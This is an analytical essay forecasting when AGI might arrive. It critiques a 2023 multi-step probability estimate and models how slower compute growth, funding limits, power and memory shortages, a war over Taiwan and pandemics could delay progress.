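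Critics also doubted that every step is necessary. A student with an even chance of passing each of five exams has a 3% chance of passing them all, but if only the total mark counts, a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. Similarly, efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips AGI needs, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. Sanders answered online that the estimates are conditional and so already allow for links between steps. Conditioning accounts for steps that tend to succeed together, but it can't correct for a step that AGI could do without. The pair let better software offset weaker chips within their cost estimate, but they allow for much less trade-off between steps.

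Interruptions also overlap, but this matters less than the other objections. Even if the five overlapped completely, so that the smaller risks occurred only in futures where the largest did too, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

A delay counts in this calculation only if it pushes AGI past the deadline. When a critic asked whether a war over Taiwan was supposed to make AGI impossible, Sanders replied that it was not, and that most wars, pandemics and depressions wouldn't delay AGI beyond 2043. The pair expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would come in the last few years before then, when a short delay would be enough to miss the deadline. With a deadline of 2100, their estimate of the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% to 72%, even though there are 57 more years in which something could go wrong,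 because AGI development would usually have time to recover.

The 38% therefore can't be applied to a forecast that AGI will arrive sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the risk of derailment substantially. Their 40% chance of war over about 20 years corresponds to a hazard rate of 2.6% a year, or a 12% chance within five years. The 38% also doesn't imply any particular net delay.

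The list also counts the ways an event might delay AGI but not the ways it might speed it up. One critic estimated a chance of about 20% that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. Sanders accepted that people could reasonably disagree about such numbers, but the method has no separate place for an event that speeds up AI.

Critics thought the most important missing route was AI that speeds up its own development. The pair had considered this but gave it little weight. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuelled them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, yet neither led to a sudden acceleration. The pair thought research lacked money rather than clever people, so AI that merely matched a human researcher at the same cost would change little. Critics replied that automated research would come well before AI could do every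 job, and would then solve many of the problems on the list. Sanders agreed that he and the critics probably disagreed most about how fast this self-improvement would be.

### The technical steps in 2026

Later evidence has undercut the cost estimate most. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, at 52 cents a puzzle. At $250,000 an hour, the bottom of the 2023 range for a human-level system, 52 cents would buy less than a hundredth of a second. Puzzles are a narrow test, but the models that METR measures also complete software tasks that take an expert hours. Some skilled intellectual work evidently needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. They gave only a 30% chance that AGI would need a hundredth of the brain's computation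 or less, which now looks too low. However, jobs that AI can't yet do might still turn out to be expensive, and their definition of AGI requires it to do nearly all jobs.

Their estimate for chips also looks too pessimistic. In early 2023 the chip designer Nvidia was earning about $16 billion a year from data centres. The pair noted that this revenue had been growing by 50% a year and thought it aggressive to assume that this growth would last until 2042. At that rate, revenue would have roughly quadrupled by the middle of 2026. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter, about 22 times the 2023 rate. Part of that increase reflects higher prices, so the number of wafers has grown less than revenue.

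Electric power is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that training might require 10 to 100 gigawatts in a few places. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at a little under one gigawatt. That is less than a tenth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure, with 16 years left.

The estimate for learning now seems too pessimistic for some kinds of work. Developers now train models by running many copies in parallel, one of the methods that the pair thought unlikely to succeed widely enough. They do this particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The method works less well where feedback is slow or expensive, and the question remains open for Sanders's examples of running a company and teaching children to swim. He also conceded that slow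 learning would not be an obstacle if AGI algorithms already existed, because there would be enough time to train the systems before 2043, so this step matters less the earlier the algorithms arrive.

It's too early to judge the estimate for robots. The required price was already plausible in 2023, when Tesla talked of selling its humanoid robot for as little as $20,000. No manufacturer is anywhere near making 40 million robots a year, but Tesla took 13 years to go from its first sports car to making a million cars a year, and that much time remains before the forecast's deadline.

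No one can yet say whether 60% was right for algorithms, either. In 2023 the pair listed things that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could not do, including planning well and learning continuously. Its successors are much better at planning, but they still cannot learn continuously, and fixing that may or may not require a breakthrough.

Suppose a reader raises the estimates for learning, cost and chips to 70% each and leaves the other two at 60%. The technical steps then multiply to 12%, and the original 38% chance of avoiding interruptions reduces this to just under 5%. Interruptions now lower the result by almost eight percentage points, compared with less than one in the original calculation. But a reader that optimistic about the technology should also expect AGI sooner, which leaves less time for interruptions, so 38% would be too low.

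## Slower growth of computing power

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the world supply only by taking a larger share of it, so growth this fast has to slow eventually, even without a war or a ban. Even a forecast that assumes uninterrupted progress should therefore allow for slower compute growth, which simply extending a trend in capabilities does not do.

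The more AI progress depends on compute, the more a slowdown in compute growth would delay AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that converts a forecast of compute into a forecast of METR's time horizon.

### From compute to time horizons

In the model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, the product of training compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A*:

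*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the rate at which *A* improves depends on *E*, the compute they spend on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Both β and λ are positive. A high β means that new ideas quickly get harder to find, and a high λ means that extra experiments help a lot. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If algorithms lag behind experiments, this ratio rises and algorithms speed up until they grow in step:

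growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*.

Compute therefore counts twice, once in training and once through experiments. If developers divide their compute between the two in constant proportions,

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady exponential rates, which implies that γ is constant. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute.

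These growth rates are logarithmic, so they should be compared by the number of doublings a year. If compute grows 4x a year (two doublings) and the horizon doubles every four months, then slowing compute growth to 2x a year (one doubling) would make the horizon double every eight months. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Many things grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so the trends alone can't show that compute drove the growth in horizon. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also examined two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give straight lines with the same slope. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single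 slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). R² rose to 0.949 after an adjustment for training choices such as giving the large Llama models no more data than the small ones. The slope implies that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is moderate support. The test had only 30 data points, many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly at the top. The test also held algorithms fixed, so it couldn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. By the estimates Whitfill and colleagues use, about half of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improved just as fast with less compute, halving compute growth would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about five and a half months, not eight.

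### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On these forecasts, compute grows roughly on trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would succeed at one-month tasks 50% of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

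The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches any given horizon later, so more of the growth has to happen in the slow years after 2028. Longer tasks have longer delays for the same reason. If AGI has to handle projects that take people years, it would come later still.

If human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress alongside experiments, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute, which the flattening lines may indicate, would change the results much more. The slowdown would then delay AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

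The main model also assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by compute and never by a shortage of researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI does AI research and speeds up progress without needing more chips. The projections would stop applying once one began. In a version of the model that includes researchers, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x, while OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year. The number of AIs doing research might grow fast enough, but they would need some of the same scarce chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x.

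Later data make the projected dates look too late. The paper extended a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every four months. In spring 2026, METR measured the Mythos preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% reliability. Reaching a month of work (about 167 hours) would take 5.8 more doublings, or just under two years at the recent rate. AI would then complete one-month tasks in early 2028, before slower compute growth could cause much delay. Even if compute growth had halved on the day of the measurement, the date would be early 2030.

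OpenAI's plans have also grown. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data centres in 2027, compared with 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. These larger plans keep compute on trend for longer, but they also use up the world's spare capacity sooner.

The faster horizon growth also fits the model poorly, because compute growth doesn't seem to have risen to match. If better algorithms caused the acceleration, progress may depend less on compute than the model implies. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offers a less encouraging explanation in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. Horizons may be rising partly because developers spend more on running a model for each task, a cost that METR's measure doesn't count. That spending can't rise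 indefinitely. In February 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because new compute and some further gains from existing methods were still on the way. He told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress.

### When growth would slow, and by how much

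OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world supply. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

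Scott Alexander expects a compute bottleneck around 2028. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives this as one reason AGI might come later than he thinks, in case algorithmic progress depends on compute more than he expects. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the pace of compute growth beyond about 2029. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, and progress that once took six years would take 20 to 25.

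The table applies the model to ten doublings of the horizon, enough to go from one-month tasks to 85-year ones. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months when compute grows 4x a year.

| Growth of compute | Horizon doubles every | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5x a year | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2x a year | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| Spending stops rising | 9 months, later over 20 | about 14 years |

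In the last row, the stock of compute triples each year until spending levels off, and each year's chips provide 30% more compute per dollar than the previous year's. Progress slows but doesn't stop, which fits Epoch AI's view that there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

The reply *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* predicts much less slowing. It argues that even if AI investment stays constant as a share of GDP, better algorithms will triple effective compute each year and better hardware will multiply it by 1.4, giving a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a fall in annual compute growth from 4x to 1.4x would also cut algorithmic progress from 3x to about 1.3x, so a tenfold gain would take 3.8 years. The historical record can't settle this disagreement,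 because compute has grown quickly throughout.

Growth in training compute may slow before growth in total compute does. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, though they could compensate by using more chips in each run.

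Longer construction times may also slow the growth of computing power. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before committing more, so longer projects slow investment. Epoch expected this to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. There is little sign of such a slowdown yet. The forecast started from growth of 2.2x a year in OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI's spending on compute has since been growing about 3x a year.

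### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May. The gap between investment and revenue is partly misleading, since the four companies also build for advertising and other cloud customers. It may also narrow, because both AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than the investment.

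Until recently, these companies could pay for the expansion out of their earnings. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four and Oracle was growing 70% a year and cash from their operations only 23%, so that spending would overtake cash in about the third quarter. This happened at Amazon, Google and Meta. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian report relaying the Financial Times, puts their combined third-quarter cash flow after investment at minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year before. Epoch's trends implied that Google and Meta wouldn't reach that point until 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

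AI companies now need lenders or shareholders to pay for further growth, and so far they have been able to raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged when the company's revenue was around $9 billion a year. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion, and Google backed the rent on the data centres. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is good evidence for the near term, but Broadcom and Google both profit from the chips they are helping to finance, so a slump in AI would weaken them as well as the borrower.

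Some sellers of computing power already consider money the main obstacle. The Information's report on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital as the primary bottleneck. These companies have to raise a great deal of it.

The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Oracle, however, expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

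Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI compute, total investment would have to more than double every year for compute to keep growing 4x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world economy. Epoch thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Without that, money would limit compute growth sometime between 2028 and 2030, even if investors remained confident.

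### A financial crash or a depression

Investors could also lose confidence suddenly. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius have been volatile because rising interest rates made investors fear that lenders would withdraw, according to another Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

Suppose AI compute has been growing 2.5x a year, and a crash then halves spending for two years. Existing chips would keep working, and the remaining money would buy more and better ones. Total compute would grow to about 1.9 times its initial level over the two years, instead of more than six times. In the model, that equals about eight months of normal progress, so AGI would arrive about 16 months later unless progress caught up afterwards.

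Catching up could be slow, because a data centre takes one to two years to build once funding returns. But bankrupt owners would leave their chips behind, and AI companies that still had money could rent them cheaply. The leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing for a while even if the total didn't. Long contracts would also make the fall less severe. As of the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

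If crashes occurred at an illustrative rate of 10% a year and each caused a net delay of 16 months, they would add an average of about eight months to a forecast that needs five years of progress. The rate probably won't stay constant. It should be highest while companies depend on borrowing, and investors are most likely to leave if AI earns less or improves more slowly than they had hoped. Crashes would therefore tend to delay AGI most in futures where it was already far off. If AI were two years from doing nearly all intellectual work, its revenue would probably keep investors interested.

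A general depression would do more damage, because it would also reduce what customers could spend on AI and might disrupt research for years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a rate of 0.5% a year for depressions. At that rate, if each depression delayed AGI by five years, the risk would add on average only six or seven weeks to a five-year forecast and about seven months to a 25-year one. That rate may now be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. A collapse in AI investment could help cause a recession, so forecasters shouldn't treat a crash and a depression as independent.

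### Electricity and grid connections

AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Developers can spread their chips across several sites, as Anthropic is doing with five new ones that total 1.43 gigawatts, but each site needs permits and a large grid connection.

Estimates differ on whether electricity supply will limit growth. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an automated summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the US can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and Patel doesn't expect electricity to be a problem. Yet if OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and continued to grow 2.5x a year, it alone would need another 18 gigawatts in 2028. Even if Patel's figure is right,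 electricity could therefore limit the fastest-growing companies from about 2028.

Epoch estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a large power plant two to three, though American plants have historically taken up to six. If developers began to address a shortage now, it might therefore ease around 2029. Last quarter, Microsoft invested $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers hadn't delivered data-centre capacity on time, though a lack of power may not have caused the delay.

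A power shortage would slow compute growth less than the power figures alone suggest, because new chips use electricity more efficiently. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its compute quadrupled. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and power grew only 1.5x a year, compute would still double every year.

### Memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Memory made up 63% of AI chip component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The market has consolidated to three suppliers. Tight supply gives them unusual power over prices, according to the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

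Memory is already a constraint, mainly through its price. If memory became 50% more expensive, the components of an AI chip would cost about 32% more. If chip prices rose in step, that would cancel roughly a year's improvement in computing power per dollar. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) points out that part of the investment planned for 2027 will pay for more expensive parts. Compute will therefore grow by less than the spending suggests.

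There is no firm date for when the memory shortage will ease. Epoch estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building an advanced one takes four to five. Those figures are for processor factories, but if memory factories take as long, upgrades begun in 2026 would add supply in 2028, and new factories begun that year would do so in 2030 or 2031. Memory limits how fast AI can expand in the meantime, but Epoch calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could still run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models.

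Research also competes with paying customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing about 10x a year and the capacity to produce it only 3–4x. If companies moved chips from experiments to serving customers, experimental compute would grow more slowly than total compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two grow together, so their model would then underestimate the delay. But customers' payments also help fund future chips.

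A forecaster shouldn't add separate delays for money, power and memory, because computing power grows only as fast as the scarcest of them allows. If a memory shortage already limits growth to 2.5x a year, a power shortage that imposes the same limit causes no further delay, and building more power plants won't speed up growth until there is more memory.

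## War over Taiwan and the loss of chip production

Shortages of money, electricity or memory would slow the growth of AI compute, but a war over Taiwan could nearly stop it. One company on the island, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost all the advanced processors that AI developers use. Taiwan governs itself, but China regards it as Chinese territory, and its law allows force as a last resort to prevent Taiwan's formal independence.

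Firms such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips and pay TSMC to manufacture them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the processors in AI chips at around 90%. Most of these processors are made with a single production process, which probably only two or three plants run. The dependence looks smaller in statistics that also count chips for other uses. In 2022 Taiwan made 69% of the world's most advanced logic chips and South Korea made the other 31%, according to Tom's Hardware.

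A processor also must be joined to its high-bandwidth memory before it can work. South Korea makes much of this memory, but TSMC owns a packaging technology that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes as particularly important for advanced AI chips. Another manufacturer could therefore make the processors and still depend on Taiwan to package them.

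### How a conflict would cut off the supply

Chip factories need a steady flow of imported materials. The Economist Intelligence Unit concluded in a report covered by Liberty Times that a conflict would at best disrupt the air and sea links that bring those materials in and take finished chips out, and at worst destroy the factories. A blockade would disrupt the links but leave the factories and their engineers in place. If China lifted it after six months, the world would have lost six months of chips plus the time needed to restart production. An invasion could do damage that lasts for years. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has six major factories in one science park at Hsinchu.

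China might hope to capture the factories intact. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI, since Western countries would lose their source of new chips. But China would probably struggle to run the captured factories. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think Taiwan is unlikely to blow up its factories but might well sabotage them. Someone could contaminate the optics of the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, or spoil the plates that carry the circuit patterns. Engineers might do this whatever the government decided.

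Even undamaged machines need constant attention from specialists, some of whom work for foreign suppliers. In ChinaTalk's 2022 interview *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the Dutch company ASML would keep sending its engineers after an invasion. He thought China could destroy Taiwan's capabilities but not take them over. In that case, AI developers everywhere would lose their supply of Taiwanese chips, and Chinese laboratories could not make up for the progress that American ones lost.

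### How long the shortage would last

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates that differ widely. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post takes this figure from a report that it links to but doesn't describe. The other is that global microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. This comes from the introduction to the ChinaTalk interview, which gives no source or calculation for it.

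The estimates measure different losses. A rival that matched TSMC's technology after 20 months would still need enough factories to replace TSMC's output. The 15-year estimate assumes that Taiwan's entire chip industry disappears, including suppliers of specialised materials that nobody else makes in quantity, and that other countries have to relearn the skills. Breckenfeld's own worst case, in which Taiwan's engineers are also unavailable, leaves the industry "a decade behind, at least". He expected new factories to take a few years to build and then to produce too many faulty chips.

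The Semiconductor Industry Association also gave an estimate between these extremes, of three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's chip factories (Taipei Times, 2021). Three years seems optimistic given Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for building an advanced factory, so three to five years seems a reasonable range if many of the engineers escape. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would evacuate them. TSMC had about 73,000 staff, and Taiwan would have to identify the irreplaceable ones and hold off the invasion long enough to move them.

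The United States has been building chip factories since those estimates appeared. TSMC's plant in Arizona is running, and Nvidia has committed to buying chips from it. Nvidia has also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Tesla is the first big customer of Samsung's new plant in Texas. But according to TechSpot, the projects under way will raise American capacity by only about half by 2030, which would still be about 10% of world output across all kinds of chips. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* quotes an estimate that TSMC's American investment could shift only 15% of its production by 2030.

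Samsung and Intel couldn't simply take over TSMC's orders. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that neither would have spare capacity, and that adapting a design to another company's manufacturing process takes a long time. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also thinks American factories are unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future.

### What developers could do with the chips they have

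Data centres outside the war zone would keep running, and most of their chips would have years of use left. If the world's AI compute has been growing 2.5x a year, 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. Suppose chips last five years. Three years into a war, only the 16% that were already more than two years old at the start would have worn out. If factories outside Taiwan kept supplying a tenth of pre-war output, they would add about 18% over the same period, so the total would hardly change. Five years into the war, however, all the pre-war chips would have worn out. Owners often retire chips because better ones are available, so they would probably keep them longer in a shortage.

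Without the war, compute would have grown almost sixteenfold in those three years. If algorithms, the source of about half of AI progress, kept improving at the usual rate, progress would run at half speed and fall 1.5 years behind. If algorithms stopped improving because researchers had no new chips for experiments, progress would fall three years behind. A two-year delay is a plausible middle figure. Compute would still grow more slowly than usual at first after chip production returned to its pre-war level, because a year's output would expand the total by about 60%, compared with the usual 150%.

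This assumes the chips have electricity. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post about wars over Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan merging into one, suggests that China and the United States might attack each other's power grids. Progress would then depend on how quickly each country repaired its grid.

A leading laboratory could still grow by taking over other companies' chips. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates this with numbers from *AI 2027*. In its scenario, an invasion in November 2026 cuts American companies' supply of new chips 12- to 18-fold, and the government gives the leading company its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. The company reaches a total of 3 × 10^29 operations 41 months after the simulation starts, compared with about 39 months at the same growth rates without the war or the transfer.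 But the transfer mostly postpones the loss. With the 18-fold cut, the company has little more than a third of the compute by month 41 that it would otherwise have had.

Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research, but they would lose revenue they would badly need in a wartime economy. *No More GPUs* suggests using smaller datasets, more efficient model designs and older chip technology. According to Yadav and Reason, training a leading model on older technology might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much.

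Governments might help the laboratories or take chips away from them. In the scenario *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory during an invasion, and replacements will take more than four years to build. The American president then limits the leading laboratory's share of chips to leave enough for other essential uses, while China pools its chips for AI. The merger in the simulation assumes the opposite American policy. Data-centre AI chips don't work in cars or missiles, so a shortage of ordinary electronics gives governments little reason to seize the existing stock. They would have more reason to ration the remaining factories' output, and armies might claim data centres for their own work. A government would favour AI research only if it thought AI could affect the outcome of the war or the balance of power afterwards.

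### Supply disruptions in 2026 and earlier

War in the Middle East threatened chipmakers' supplies in 2026. Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory for AI chips, depend on helium from Qatar to cool silicon wafers during production. Wccftech's *The Middle East Conflict Is Brewing a Chip & Memory Supply Chain* predicted that stockpiles would limit the effect at first but warned of major problems if the war lasted weeks or months. In the war's third week, Barclays analysts questioned whether the industry could maintain its supplies of power and raw materials, Wccftech reported.

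Those were warnings, and later figures don't show a large loss. Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the biggest cloud companies' investment both kept growing quickly through the summer. These totals don't show how many chips the factories would have made without the war, and some of the spending reflects higher prices. Still, the growth makes it unlikely that the war delayed AI by more than a few months.

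Chip factories can stockpile helium to protect themselves from a distant war, but their customers have no comparable protection against losing the factories. ChinaTalk reports that American companies held only five days' worth of chips during the shortage that followed the pandemic. The shortage was about 20% of supply and affected 169 industries, and Goldman Sachs estimated that it would reduce GDP growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. It mostly involved cheaper chips, so it is weak evidence of how AI research would fare without new processors.

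### How likely a war is

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites forecasts from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Around the start of 2026, Manifold's users gave a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance that it would do so before 2030. The article says 22% seems a bit high, but also that these markets probably don't count blockades or other actions short of a full invasion, and that markets on more limited conflicts gave higher odds.

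Together, the two figures imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens before 2028, or a hazard rate of about 11% a year. The superforecasters whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited in 2023 implied only about 3% a year for a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan, which should be more likely than an invasion because it is a broader event. The danger may have grown since 2023, but Manifold's users may also be more inclined than superforecasters to expect dramatic events.

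China's armed forces reportedly aim to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan by 2027, a target China could meet without attacking. Slower economic growth and an ageing population may later weaken China relative to the United States, so its leaders might see the next few years as their best opportunity to attack. If so, the annual risk of war would fall once those years had passed peacefully.

The table shows how much a war might add to three forecasts. It assumes progress runs at a third of its normal speed for three years, which gives the two-year delay estimated above. Unlike the earlier formula for repeated interruptions, it counts only one war, because Taiwan's factories are unlikely to recover and be lost again.

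| Years of progress AGI needs | Chance of war first at 3% a year | Chance of war first at 11% a year | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 2 to 5 weeks |
| 8 | 21% | 59% | 5 to 13 months |
| 24 | 51% | 93% | 12 to 22 months |

The expected delay in the top row is tiny partly because the war would interrupt only the last few months of work. The highest figure in the bottom row is the least credible, since it extrapolates odds for the next few years over 25 years. A short blockade, or an invasion that left the factories running, would cause less delay than the table shows.

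### Whether the war would be about AI

The table treats the risk of war as unrelated to AI progress, but in scenarios written by AI forecasters, AI is usually the cause. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade only because the United States has pulled ahead in compute. In another scenario mentioned in the forum post, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development.

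The post's writer thinks war may well come before either government takes AGI seriously, and for reasons unrelated to AI. China has been building landing barges and rehearsing amphibious assaults with civilian ferries, and Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want to secure Taiwan in his lifetime. Such a war could interrupt AI research by accident, and governments that didn't see AI as decisive would have little reason to protect that research. The United States might even let China have better access to Taiwan's chips as part of a peace settlement.

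The argument is strongest if AGI is still some years away. The writer relied on a model from the AI Futures Project that put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that this was misleading about the group's views. The writer conceded that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The group has since moved its dates earlier and now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, an unrelated war would have to start within months to come before that.

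Strategy games about an AI race somewhat support the view that AI would be the cause of a war over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan and led it to seize TSMC's factories, which set Western AI companies back significantly. But people playing a game about AI naturally think about chips, and real leaders have many other reasons to want or avoid a war.

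If AI is the cause of the war, the yearly risk of war rises as AGI approaches and China sees the United States gaining an advantage. Even someone who expects AGI in 2027 would then have to take the risk seriously. But if the war began with six months of work left and slowed progress to a third of normal speed, that work would take 18 months, a delay of one year instead of two. Governments fighting over AI would probably also give their leading laboratories whatever chips were left, which would shorten the delay further.

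## Pandemics, nuclear war and human extinction

A war over Taiwan would slow AI mainly by cutting off the supply of chips. A severe pandemic or a nuclear war could also kill researchers, disrupt the trade that power plants and chip factories depend on, and divert money from research. At worst, either would destroy the companies, universities and governments that support the work. Events that bad are much rarer than the pandemics and wars that forecasters usually count.

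### Why a million deaths need not delay AGI

Samotsvety's 2024 estimates have wide ranges. The group put the chance of a year with over a million deaths within the next decade at 23% for war (range 18% to 40%) and 22% for natural pandemics (10% to 30%). It put the chance of a third world war at 12% (5% to 40%).

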